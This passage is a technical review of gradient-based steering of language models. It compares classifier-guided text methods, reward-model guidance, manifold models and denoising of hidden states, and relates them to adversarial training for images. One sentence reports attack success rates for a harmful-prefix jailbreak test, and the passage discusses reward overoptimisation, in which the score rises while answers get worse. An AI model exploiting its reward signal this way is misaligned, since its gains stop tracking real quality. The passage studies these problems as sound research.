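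The guiding classifier rated the texts from COLD, BOLT and DAB more positive than the Yelp classifier did, by 0.18, 0.16 and 0.10. MuCoLa had no such gap. Part of each gap could be false gain, but the film-review classifier mostly agreed with the guiding one, so differences between the types of review may explain much of it. The comparison also lacks scores for unsteered text, so it doesn't show how much each method gained. COLD's 0.52 on the Yelp classifier may be little higher than unsteered text would score.

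DAB's advantage was less consistent for toxicity. The highest Perspective score for each prompt averaged 0.21 with DAB and 0.26 with BOLT, but Perspective classified 6.8% of the text from each method as toxic.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models also revise all positions together, so they face a similar choice between vectors and tokens. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) supports using tokens throughout because models that work on embeddings often drift into "meaningless" regions of the space, where choosing the nearest token gives unrelated words and incoherent text. Projection is meant to prevent this failure, but here the failure occurs without any classifier pushing the vectors.

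Newer continuous models do much better. *GRAFT* (Yang and Pan, 2026) describes models such as ELF that convert embeddings to words only at the last step but write about as well as models that work from left to right. According to the experiments with ELF, the improvement comes from not choosing words at each step. A model can therefore work well with vectors between words when its training includes them. An attribute classifier trained on finished text has no such training, so these results don't show that its gradient would be reliable at the intermediate steps.

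With late conversion, rare words also appeared at only 0.42 to 0.77 times their rate in human text, because the models average over the candidate words at each position, which favours common words. Yang and Pan's method commits to some rare words while the model's predictions are still uncertain, then generates the text again around them, which raised the rate to between 0.82 and 1.10 times the human one. Neither paper's results involve steering with an attribute classifier, but the same averaging could remove an attribute that depends on a rare word.

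### Real tokens and reward models

Recent work on larger language models often replaces the attribute classifier with a reward model, a network trained to rate answers. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses the reward model's gradient only to select real tokens. Its method, GGRO, finds positions where the language model's prediction of the next word is uncertain. It inserts a token there that the gradient suggests, and the language model continues the text. GGRO repeats this a few times and keeps the continuation with the highest reward.

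Lin and Zhang compared GGRO with SEA and best-of-64. SEA uses Langevin dynamics to change the logits directly, much as COLD does. Best-of-64 samples 64 ordinary answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The language model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated helpfulness, and the other two columns show the percentage of correct answers on two sets of exam-style questions.

| Method | Helpfulness | ARC-Challenge (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
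|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 8.03 | 84.0 | 44.1 |
| SEA | 7.34 | 87.8 | 49.9 |
| Best-of-64 | 8.67 | 92.8 | 52.5 |
| GGRO | 8.75 | 94.3 | 54.0 |

SEA improved the exam results but made answers less helpful than unsteered ones. Lin and Zhang say that SEA's changes to the logits often lead to incoherent text. On a 3-billion-parameter model, SEA was worse than no steering on all three measures. GGRO improved all three on both models.

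The gradient accounts for only a small part of GGRO's gain on the exam questions. When Lin and Zhang replaced the gradient-based candidates with ordinary samples and still kept the best continuation, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.0% on ARC-Challenge and from 54.0% to 52.9% on MMLU-Pro. The gradient mattered more for safety. In a test that starts the model's answer with harmful text, attacks succeeded 26% of the time with the gradient and 38% without it. Choosing tokens at random in proportion to their gradient scores, instead of always taking the top one, often introduced incoherent words, although all of them were real tokens.

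Lin and Zhang's sampling test gives the clearest evidence that fluent text and real tokens don't prevent false gains. They sampled between 2 and 48 answers from the language model in the usual way, with no altered vectors or gradients, and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the reward kept rising, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose at first and then fell. GGRO's accuracy kept rising throughout their tests, but they tried at most eight refinements per segment, so a similar decline could begin later.

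## Does keeping to a learned model of the manifold help?

Projection onto real tokens is possible for embeddings because the vocabulary lists the allowed vectors. Sentence vectors and hidden states have no such list, so a method has to learn from data where the natural ones lie. In most published tests, a learned model of the manifold made steered text more fluent or kept it closer to the original. There is less evidence on whether it prevents false gains, where the attribute classifier's score improves but the text does not, because few of the tests compared the score with the finished text.

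### A discriminator for sentence vectors

Mai, Pappas and colleagues (2020), in *Plug and Play Autoencoders for Conditional Text Generation*, trained an autoencoder on ordinary sentences and then kept it fixed. In their method, Emb2Emb, a small network Φ learns to turn the vector z of an input sentence into the vector of the wanted output, which the decoder converts into words. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell the encoder's vectors from those that Φ produces. If D is its estimate of the probability that a vector came from the encoder, Φ learns to minimise

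loss = task loss − λ · log D(Φ(z))

Training alternates between Φ and the discriminator. If Φ produces vectors that score high but differ from those of real sentences, the discriminator soon trains on them as examples of edited vectors. The attribute classifier stays fixed, so it never gets such corrections.

For sentiment, the task loss has two parts. One is low when the classifier assigns the target sentiment to Φ(z), and the other is low when Φ(z) stays close to z, which should preserve the content. Emb2Emb therefore uses the classifier's gradient to train Φ's weights rather than to change a single vector.

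Mai and colleagues tested the weight λ most thoroughly on sentence simplification, where the training data include correct outputs and the task needs no attribute classifier. All three designs they tried for Φ produced text closer to human simplifications with the discriminator than without it, but only within some range of λ. The discriminator improved SARI, a measure of simplicity, by 23%. Performance on sentiment transfer also dropped markedly without the discriminator. The best λ for that task was 0.008, the smallest of the five values tried, so an even smaller one might have worked better.

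They also compared Emb2Emb with Fast-Gradient-Iterative-Modification, which follows only the classifier's gradient. The task was to make negative restaurant reviews positive. They used a separate classifier to evaluate the decoded sentences, and word overlap with the input to measure how much content remained. The table shows each method at its most accurate setting.

| Method | Judged positive (%) | Word overlap with the input | Added computing time, relative to Emb2Emb |
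|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 96.8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Classifier's gradient alone | 94.9 | 10.8 | 70 |
| Emb2Emb, then gradient steps on the whole loss | 93.1 | 18.1 | 2,820 |
| Emb2Emb | 87.1 | 22.1 | 1 |

At least according to the separate classifier, the gradient alone rarely failed to change the sentiment, so there were few false gains for the discriminator to prevent. Emb2Emb with gradient steps kept 68% more of the input's wording at slightly lower accuracy. Part of that improvement must come from the content term, which the gradient-only method lacks.

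The gradient may have worked so well partly because Mai and colleagues added random noise to the classifier's input vectors during training. Noise points in every direction, so the training examples also covered some of the space around the manifold and constrained the gradient in directions that leave it.

Giving the classifier more weight could still make the text worse. One review began "definitely disappointed that i could not use my birthday gift". When the classifier's term made up 90% of the task loss, Emb2Emb changed this to "definitely not disappointed that i could use my birthday gift", as the task required. At 95% and 99%, it only deleted the "not" before "use", so the text still expressed disappointment.

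### Sampling in a space of 64 numbers

Emb2Emb adds a model of the manifold to an existing vector space. In *Composable Text Controls in Latent Space with ODEs*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022) instead trained the space to follow a known distribution. Their method, LatentOps, uses a variational autoencoder to represent each sentence as 64 numbers, and training pushes these vectors towards a standard normal distribution. If this worked perfectly, nearly every vector drawn from that distribution would decode into a natural sentence. The decoder is GPT-2 Large with a few parts retrained.

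To produce a vector with attribute a, LatentOps solves an ordinary differential equation, which gives the vector's rate of change at each moment:

dz = −½ β(t) · [ z + ∇ log p(z) + ∇ log p(a|z) ] dt

β(t) sets the speed. Time runs backwards, so dt is negative and z moves in the direction of the bracket. For a standard normal distribution, ∇ log p(z) is −z, which cancels the first term and leaves only the classifier's gradient.

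After the start, no term therefore pulls the vector back towards natural sentences. But the equation runs for a fixed time, and because LatentOps doesn't rescale the gradient as PPLM does, the vector moves more slowly as the classifier becomes certain. The small latent space also leaves fewer directions in which tiny changes can add up. However, the derivation assumes that the classifier's term is the same at every noise level, although noise should make an attribute harder to recognise, so the samples may not follow the intended distribution exactly.

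The normal distribution used to choose starting vectors was also an imperfect model of the manifold. Vectors drawn from it didn't always give coherent text, because the vectors of real sentences didn't follow it exactly. Liu and colleagues instead trained a small generator on real sentence vectors and started from its output.

The table compares LatentOps with PPLM on restaurant reviews. Each method's classifiers were trained on 200 labelled examples per class. Each cell gives PPLM's result first. The last column gives MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of texts resembles human writing, from 0 to 1.

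| Attribute | Correct attribute (%) | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 86 / 99 | 11.8 / 30.4 | 0.10 / 0.81 |
| Tense | 60 / 96 | 13.9 / 36.7 | 0.09 / 0.85 |
| Formality | 62 / 97 | 14.8 / 36.3 | 0.08 / 0.77 |

A separate BERT classifier judged sentiment and formality, so LatentOps's advantage on those attributes doesn't come only from satisfying its own classifiers. Its texts were also more varied. They had higher perplexity than real reviews, which scored 15.9, but the model used to measure it had been trained much like PPLM's own language model, so this measure favours PPLM. Some outputs were plainly positive but odd, such as "the shop is authentic , their hair is great". LatentOps took 5.5 seconds to write 150 sentences, compared with 53 minutes for PPLM.

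The comparison doesn't show how much of LatentOps's advantage over PPLM comes from keeping to the manifold. LatentOps's classifier scores a vector for the whole sentence, whereas PPLM steers word by word, and Liu and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy mainly to this difference. They tested only single sentences, and it's uncertain whether a vector of 64 numbers could represent a longer text.

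Gains could also disappear in decoding. When editing sentences, LatentOps adds small random changes to the final vector, decodes each variant and keeps the best text. With two variants, 75% of the edited reviews had the target sentiment, and with 20 variants, 95% did. For one review saying that something wasn't very good, two of the 20 variants were the original sentence unchanged.

### Noising and denoising a hidden state

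Current language models don't compress a text into one vector whose distribution is shaped during training, but the distribution of their hidden states can be learned afterwards. Luo and colleagues did this by training diffusion models on a billion hidden states. Each diffusion model was given natural hidden states mixed with random noise and learned to predict how to remove the noise.

To correct a steered hidden state x, they first rescale its coordinates to the usual mean and spread. They then mix it with noise:

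x_t = (1 − t) · x + t · noise

With the noise level set to t = 0.5, the diffusion model removes the noise in 20 steps. This should produce a natural hidden state that still resembles x, and the language model continues from there. A larger t allows a stronger correction but keeps less of x. "Natural" here means statistically typical, so there may be no prompt that produces the corrected state exactly.

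The earlier worked example shows how this can help and how it can fail. Each text in that example had an attribute of −1 or +1 and a third coordinate of zero. If the two kinds of text are equally common, an exact denoiser sets the third coordinate to zero and moves the attribute to +1 when its noisy value is above zero and to −1 otherwise. The table gives the chance that a negative text ends up positive.

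| Change before denoising | Attribute before denoising | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −1 | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| The gradient step from the earlier example | −0.68 | 0.3% | 25% | 43% |
| Mean difference | 1 | 100% | 84% | 60% |
| Twice the mean difference | 3 | 100% | 99.9% | 77% |

The gradient step raised the score mostly by changing the third coordinate. Denoising undoes that change and removes the false gain, but little steering is left. At t = 0.5, the text is positive only 25% of the time, compared with 16% without steering. Steering by twice the mean difference overshoots the positive texts, and denoising then brings the state back to +1 almost every time.

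In the last two rows, an exact denoiser would work best with little noise. But a learned denoiser is trained only on mixtures of noise and natural states, so a heavily steered state with little noise would be unlike its training data. Adding more noise makes the input more like that data but erases more of the original text.

### Stronger concepts at the same fluency

Luo and colleagues tested denoising with three kinds of fixed steering vector: 500 sparse-autoencoder features, vectors for the traits evil, sycophantic and hallucinating, and a mean-difference vector for positive sentiment. None came from an attribute classifier's gradient. In all three settings, a language-model judge gave higher concept ratings at equal fluency with denoising than without. A separate sentiment classifier, applied to 1,000 completions, showed the same improvement for positive and negative targets.

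Denoising helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average hidden state, as the worked example suggests. Larger diffusion models trained on more data improved concept strength and fluency. This supports the idea that denoising helps because the diffusion model captures natural hidden states well, since any benefit from merely shortening the steering vector wouldn't depend on the quality of the model.

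With denoising, the vector for evil could be 50% stronger, at 3.0 instead of 2.0, for the same fluency rating of 34 out of 100. This difference overstates the benefit, because denoising also shortens the shift. If natural states follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s in some direction, an exact denoiser at t = 0.5 multiplies a shift in that direction by

s / √(s² + 1)

For s = 1 this is 0.71, which would reduce a strength of 3.0 to about 2.1. The higher concept ratings at equal fluency are therefore better evidence than the greater strength.

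The same formula explains how denoising can undo steering. When s = 0.1, denoising leaves only a tenth of the shift. A concept that is rare in the training texts may lie along a direction with such a small s, and denoising would then remove most of the shift towards it along with the damage. A concept whose hidden states form a separate cluster might survive, as positive texts do in the worked example.

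In one of Luo and colleagues' sentiment examples, denoising seems to have undone the steering. The prompt was about government plans announced the year before. With steering alone, the model wrote "to build a new" followed by a number with a very long run of zeros. With denoising, and a steering vector a third stronger, it wrote about a "1,000km long railway line", which is fluent but not noticeably positive. Positive sentiment often does survive denoising, though. For example, given a prompt about still doing something, the model recommended a "great book".

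Their ratings covered the concept and fluency but not relevance to the instruction, which *AxBench* also measures, so they may miss a drop in relevance. For example, when the denoised model was steered with a vector for proper nouns and dates and asked to solve an equation, it invented a history of the equation.

The diffusion model doesn't reproduce the distribution of real hidden states exactly. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real hidden states was 5.9, compared with 2.6 between two samples of real ones. Noising and denoising unsteered states also made the language model's predictions slightly worse. The diffusion model treats each position separately, so the hidden states in a text could each look natural but form an unnatural combination. It also isn't given the hidden state from before steering. Luo and colleagues suggest supplying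 this state to reduce the loss of information.

### Following a curve instead of a straight line

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* models a much smaller part of the manifold. The method gives Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averages the hidden states for each correct answer, and reduces these averages to 64 dimensions. It then fits a smooth curve through them in calendar order, forming a loop. To steer from one day to another, it replaces the model's hidden state with successive points along the curve.

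A straight line between two days cuts across the loop. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies. In the experiments, steering along the curve moved the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday in order, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours.

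To measure how natural the answers were, the paper fits another curve through the model's unsteered answer probabilities. It then adds up the distance from this curve over the whole steering path. For two sets of probabilities p and q, the distance is

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

This is zero when the two are identical. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 for the curved path and 0.93 for the straight one. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, it was on average 2.8 times lower for the curved path.

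Both paths end at the same average hidden state, so these results compare the routes to it. Someone who wants positive text cares mostly about the end point, and a steering vector of the right length could already reach it. Avoiding the middle of the loop matters more when the target is a small change or an intermediate value. The tests also used concepts with a known order and measured effects only on the next token. The paper leaves abstract traits such as sycophancy to future work.

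One of the experiments used gradients, though none used an attribute classifier. An optimiser searched for hidden states that would make the answers follow the natural sequence, and on weekdays the path it found matched the fitted curve better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42). But the search could move only in 32 directions in which natural hidden states vary strongly, so there was little room for it to leave the manifold. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a gradient can find the manifold by itself if its target is natural output.

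### Where the data are thin

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, tested the fitted curve on the same four tasks with the instruction-tuned version of the model. Their own method uses an encoder trained to place hidden states close together if they lead to similar answers. It follows the shortest path according to the encoder's distances, so it needs neither labelled averages nor a known order. The table uses the same kind of naturalness measure, where lower is better, but its numbers aren't comparable with those above.

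| Task | Prompts per answer | Straight line | Fitted curve | Learned distances | Target's final probability, straight line / learned distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 147 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 / 0.20 |
| Months | 92 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 / 0.47 |
| Letters | 50 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 / 0.07 |
| Ages | 12 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 / 0.79 |

For weekdays, the fitted curve here was no more natural than the straight line. At the end of either path, the target day was the model's most likely answer for only 29% of pairs. The different version of Llama may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier paper.

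The learned distances gave much more natural paths on weekdays and months, but less natural ones on letters and ages. They did worse with fewer prompts per answer, as one would expect if the encoder had too little data between answers. But the number of possible answers also rose, from 7 to 91, so either or both changes could be responsible. Even the 147 weekday prompts per answer are 21 rewordings of seven questions. Oozeer and colleagues don't settle on a cause, and note that they trained each encoder from only one random start.

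Naturalness can't be the only test, because the straight line scored better on ages partly by changing the answers so little, as the last column shows. The comparison of final probabilities isn't entirely fair either, because the learned-distance method replaced all 4,096 numbers of the hidden state while the other two changed only a 64-dimensional part. When Oozeer and colleagues restricted their encoders to those 64 dimensions, the results hardly differed from the straight line's.

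### Would the correction hold against a classifier's gradient?

Emb2Emb and LatentOps followed an attribute classifier's gradient, but the methods for current language models did not. Denoising may help with gradients too, because it removes a shift off the manifold regardless of what caused it, as in the worked example.

A method that recomputes its gradient could also exploit errors in the model of the manifold, which a fixed steering vector cannot do. If the gradient passes through both the classifier and the manifold model, it favours vectors that both score incorrectly. This could happen in Emb2Emb's final gradient steps. The discriminator is trained on Φ's latest vectors until then, but it isn't updated on the new vectors these steps reach, so its gradient there can be as misleading as the attribute classifier's. Mai and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

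The search would have no direct access to the manifold model if it used the gradient of the classifier alone and denoising followed each step. In the worked example, one such cycle turns a negative text positive 25% of the time and a positive text negative 9% of the time. After many cycles, about 73% of the vectors would be those of positive texts, compared with 50% if the cycles only added and removed noise. But if content followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each cycle would keep only 71% of the original value and ten cycles would keep about 3%, so the result would be a natural positive text almost unrelated to the original.

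## How close is the parallel with adversarial images?

Image researchers first found that following a classifier's gradient can raise a score without adding what the score is meant to measure, and they also developed most of the tested remedies. The calculation is the same for images and text, but the purpose of the change differs, and so does what happens to the changed input.

An attacker tries to change the classifier's output without people noticing a difference, and so keeps the change to the image small. Steering is meant to produce a difference that readers notice, which usually takes a larger change. If steering raised the classifier's score but readers noticed nothing, the whole gain would be false, even though the same result would make a perfect attack. Steering methods that take many full-length steps have more in common with Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's fooling images, which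 didn't have to resemble any photograph.

An altered image is still an image, and saving it rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels, which moves the pixel by at most 0.5/255. The smaller attacks in Crawford and colleagues' study moved pixels by up to 3/255, so most of that change survives rounding. Replacing an altered embedding with the nearest token is much coarser rounding. It can completely remove a useful change, which has no equivalent in images, but it can also remove a meaningless change before it reaches the reader.

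Altering hidden states adds another step, because the language model continues from the altered state. The change has to make this second network, besides the classifier, write the desired words, whereas an altered image only has to look right to the viewer.

People can also look at an altered image, or at the gradient drawn as a picture, and see whether it contains stripes or static. This made it easier for image researchers to discover that the classifier's training largely determines whether its gradient adds visible features. Nobody can inspect a hidden state this way. If steered text lacks the attribute, the cause may be the classifier's gradient, the conversion into words or the language model, and the text alone doesn't show which.

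### Images from a classifier alone

The training method that matters most is adversarial training. For each training image x with label y, it finds the change δ, no longer than ε, that most increases the classifier's loss L, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image:

minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A classifier that withstands such changes is called robust. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used one to make pictures without a generative model. They drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of one class, then followed the gradient that raised the score for that class. The results were recognisable pictures of the intended animals and objects. This method is the same as the (0, 1, 0) setting of *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, apart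 from the choice of starting image and a limit on the distance from it. With an ordinary classifier, that setting produces fooling images.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the robust classifier's pictures had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. This score is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently. The pictures did much worse than BigGAN's on Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower (36.0 against 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to their pictures being "essentially adversarial examples", which often raise the confidence of other classifiers too. A second classifier may therefore overrate the result even when a gradient adds visible features.

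The robust classifier's gradient was useful even though the classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet. But when Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier to tell horses from zebras, using a different limit on the changes, following its gradient didn't convincingly turn one animal into the other. They suggest that on such an easy task a classifier may rely on the background instead of the animal.

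### Why robustness changes the gradient

The two linear classifiers in the earlier worked example, with weights (0, 2, 6) and (0, 2, 0), agreed on the score of every real text, and each text's logit was 2 units from zero, on the correct side. The most harmful change of length ε moves a linear logit by ε‖w‖ towards the wrong side. With ε = 0.5, this shift is 3.16 for the first classifier, which then misclassifies every text, and 1 for the second, which still classifies every text correctly. Adversarial training therefore favours the second classifier, whose gradient stays in the plane of real texts.

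The limit ε also has to be no greater than 1. Above that, an attack can move a text's attribute from −1 past zero, so that the text really is closer to the positive texts than to the negative ones. No linear classifier can withstand this, and the best solution in training would be to shrink all the weights to zero.

Srinivas and colleagues connect robustness and gradients more generally. They add small random noise to an input and compare the average squared change in the score S when the noise is purely off-manifold with the change when it points in all directions. Noise u changes the score by about ∇S · u, so for noise with standard deviation σ the two averages are σ²‖(I − T)∇S‖² and σ²‖∇S‖², where T projects onto the manifold's tangent space. Their ratio equals the share of a small gradient step's gain that comes from leaving the manifold. At least for small noise, a score is therefore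 insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold.

Robust training produces this property even though it penalises sensitivity in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that this is because a classifier needs its score to change along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but can become less sensitive in directions that leave the manifold without losing any accuracy. They don't have a full proof of this for neural networks.

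Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support the argument. Networks trained with little or no robustness reacted more to noise across the manifold than along it. As training put more weight on robustness, sensitivity across the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. When that weight increased further, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The networks' gradients looked most like those of a diffusion model of the images when the networks were moderately robust. *MAGIC* (2022) works in that intermediate range, guiding image synthesis with a mildly robust classifier that remains highly accurate.

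Srinivas and colleagues also separate the parts of an image that carry information about its label from those that don't. They proved that the gradient of the best possible classifier contains only the informative parts. In a test on handwritten digits with an added letter "A" that was unrelated to the digit, a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. But a background that tends to appear with zebras does carry information about the label. Similarly, exclamation marks that tend to appear in positive reviews carry information about sentiment, so steering with a robust classifier might still add them to a complaint.

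### Guiding an image generator

Most text steering combines a classifier with a language model. Its closest image counterpart is classifier guidance, in which a classifier's gradient shifts the image towards the desired class at each denoising step of a diffusion model.

Kawar and colleagues compared two classifiers for guiding the same diffusion model on ImageNet. Both were trained on images with varying amounts of noise, like those that occur during generation, but one was also adversarially trained to be robust to attacks of length up to 0.5. Without guidance, FID was 5.91. The ordinary classifier lowered it to 2.97 and the robust one to 2.85, so adversarial training accounted for only a small part of the improvement. The diffusion model also received the target class as input, which left less room for either classifier to improve the results.

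They also measured precision, the share of generated images that fall within the region of real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall within the region of generated ones.

| Guidance strength | Ordinary classifier: precision / recall | Robust classifier: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.82 / 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.47 |
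| 4 | 0.86 / 0.37 | 0.89 / 0.39 |

Stronger guidance kept more images within the region of real ones but made them less varied. At each strength, the robust classifier did at least as well as the ordinary one on both measures. Its recall, the measure of variety, was lower in the main comparison (0.56 against 0.59), but that comparison used the best strength for each classifier, which was 1 for the robust one and 0.5 for the ordinary one.

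People saw a modest difference when they judged which image in each of 200 pairs was more realistic and closer to the description. They preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. The figures fell to 35.0% and 13.5% when a preference required agreement from more than 70% of those who chose a side.

Kawar and colleagues also followed each classifier's gradient without the diffusion model, allowing changes up to length 100, which is 200 times the length used in training. In their examples, following the robust classifier's gradient still added recognisable features of the target class. This is encouraging because steering text also often requires changes much larger than those a classifier was trained to withstand, but a few pictures don't establish how often it works.

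### Training on noise instead of attacks

The ordinary classifier in that comparison may have done well because it was trained on noisy images, which also cover some of the space around the manifold. In the worked example, suppose the two kinds of text are equally common and training adds normal noise with standard deviation 1 to every coordinate. The third coordinate then contains only noise, and the best classifier has weights (0, 2, 0), the same as the classifier with the good gradient.

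In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) guided a diffusion model towards an indigo bird with a classifier trained only on clean photographs. In one failed attempt, the classifier's loss fell to a low level even though the picture was wrong. They then took 1,000 gradient steps from a random background without a diffusion model. A noise-trained classifier produced something that resembled the target bird, but the one trained on clean photographs did not.

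Their explanation is that noise makes a classifier smoother. If a function never exceeds C, its average over noise with standard deviation σ can change by at most about 0.8C/σ per unit of distance. With C = 1 and σ = 1, an averaged probability can't jump from 0.12 to 0.99 in one step of length 1, as the unaveraged probability did in the worked example. But this limits only how steep the score is. Averaging a trained linear classifier's probability over noise doesn't change the direction of its gradient, so the noise has to be present during training to change the weights.

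For already trained image classifiers, Shen and colleagues average the gradient over ten random transformations of the picture, such as shifting, resizing or recolouring it. Colours and shapes of the target then appear in the gradient, though the researchers say that training is necessary to remove the problem entirely. These transformations leave the subject of the picture intact, and there are no obvious equivalent transformations for hidden states.

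Another option is to denoise the image before the classifier scores it. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, trained a classifier on clean photographs of faces. Its accuracy fell to chance after less than a quarter of the noise steps, and guidance failed completely when they used the classifier without modification. Accuracy recovered when the classifier scored the diffusion model's estimate of the finished image, but the gradient still changed abruptly from step to step. They therefore replaced the gradient with a moving average, which at each step takes 99% of the previous average and 1% of the new gradient.

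With both changes, FID against real faces of the target class reached 13.9, better than with a noise-trained classifier. Vaeth and colleagues measured accuracy with the guiding classifier itself, so the high accuracy they report isn't independent evidence. On larger images, that classifier labeled more than 99% of the results female, although faces that would otherwise have been male changed only slightly.

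The worked example suggests that the denoising matters more than the averaging. The useless third component of the gradient is the same at every step, so a moving average keeps it. An exact denoiser always sets the third coordinate to zero, so that coordinate no longer affects the score, and the gradient taken through the denoiser has no third component. Luo and colleagues' diffusion models would allow the gradient to be taken through a denoiser for hidden states as well, though steering could then exploit the diffusion models' errors too.

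Recent image work still uses adversarial training. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise when a partly generated image has strayed from the paths that lead to real photographs, and followed its gradient to correct the image. Further corrections gave inconsistent improvements without adversarial training, but with it the corrections lowered FID on CIFAR-10 from 4.34 to 3.47. A model that directly estimated the direction towards those paths did slightly better, at 3.37. A generative model may therefore be a better guide than even a robust classifier for staying near natural data, but it would still need a classifier or something similar to supply the attribute.

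### Adversarial training on word embeddings

No published experiment appears to have compared a robust attribute classifier with an ordinary one for steering text. Adversarial training for text classifiers does exist. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied it to word embeddings. If g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to all the embeddings in a text, they add

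r = −ε · g / ‖g‖

and train the classifier to give the correct label anyway. They also rescale the embeddings, because the network could otherwise make them so large that a change of length ε hardly mattered.

"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" points out that an altered embedding matches no word, so an attacker who can only choose words could never submit it. The paper therefore presents its method only as a way to make classifiers more accurate, not as a defence. Gradient steering is different because it does give altered embeddings to the classifier.

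On film reviews, adversarial training reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random noise reduced it only to 7.20%, because the effects of random changes on the loss mostly cancel out. A variant that also used unlabelled reviews reached 5.91%. Adversarial training also improved the embeddings by moving "bad" from among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" to nineteenth. The two had been close because they fit into the same sentences.

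Miyato and colleagues didn't use the gradient to change a text, so their results don't show whether adversarial training would make it better for steering. They chose ε partly by accuracy on held-out reviews, and the best value for steering could be larger. The separation of "good" and "bad" may not carry over to MuCoLa, because its classifier has to share the language model's embeddings and adversarial training could change only the later layers. Adversarial training might still help MuCoLa, because MuCoLa uses the gradient at one token to choose another some distance away, and a smoother score makes that guess more reliable.

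Making PPLM's linear classifier robust would help less, because it would not change how GPT-2's own layers respond to a soft token.

### What noise would do to a linear probe

For a linear classifier, one can calculate the effect of training on noise. If the hidden states of both classes are normally distributed with covariance Σ, and training adds noise with standard deviation σ, the best weights change from Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) to

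w = (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

As σ grows, the noise outweighs the natural variation and the weights turn towards the mean difference. In the earlier example with two correlated features, the classifier's negative weight on formality made steered text less formal. The table shows how noise changes that weight relative to the weight on the first feature. Accuracy is for noise-free texts, with both classes equally common.

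| Noise in training (σ) | Relative weight on formality | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | 87 |
| 1 | −0.45 | 79 |
| 3 | −0.09 | 71 |
| Mean difference | 0 | 69 |

Training with noise makes the classifier's direction better for steering but worse for detection, much as strong robust training does with images. But as the noise increases, a linear classifier's direction approaches the difference between the class means, which can be computed without training. Noise or adversarial training would be more useful for a non-linear classifier such as the one in K-Steering, whose gradient can become less reliable as the hidden state moves away from natural ones.

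Work on text offers some indirect evidence. Mai and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy vectors, and its gradient alone changed the sentiment of most reviews, but they did not report the same test for a classifier trained without noise. Diffusion-LM, a 2022 language model that gradually turns noise into word embeddings, is closest to the image setting because its guiding classifiers also work on noisy vectors. They are trained on such vectors, so they should be less likely to err on them during generation, though the final output must still be converted into words.

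### Classifiers that model the text

A generative classifier doesn't learn the boundary between classes directly. It uses one language model of positive texts and another of negative texts, or one model with two different instructions, and compares the probabilities they assign to a text x. If the classes are equally common, its logit is

S(x) = log p(x | positive) − log p(x | negative)

Kumar and colleagues tried one version of MuCoLa that needed no training, since it only compared GPT-2's probabilities for the text after a description of each sentiment. The three outside classifiers rated 87.3%, 91.0% and 93.0% of the resulting texts positive, between 3 and 14 percentage points more than with the ordinary classifier trained on film reviews. Because the untrained version was not trained on labelled reviews, it is also less likely to share the errors of classifiers that were.

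Its texts were less predictable, with a perplexity of 53.0, compared with 27.9 for the ordinary classifier and 38.6 for unsteered text. Their grammar was also slightly worse, with 77.2% passing an automatic check instead of 80.8%. MuCoLa gives both kinds of classifier only real tokens, so the comparison doesn't test how they respond to altered vectors.

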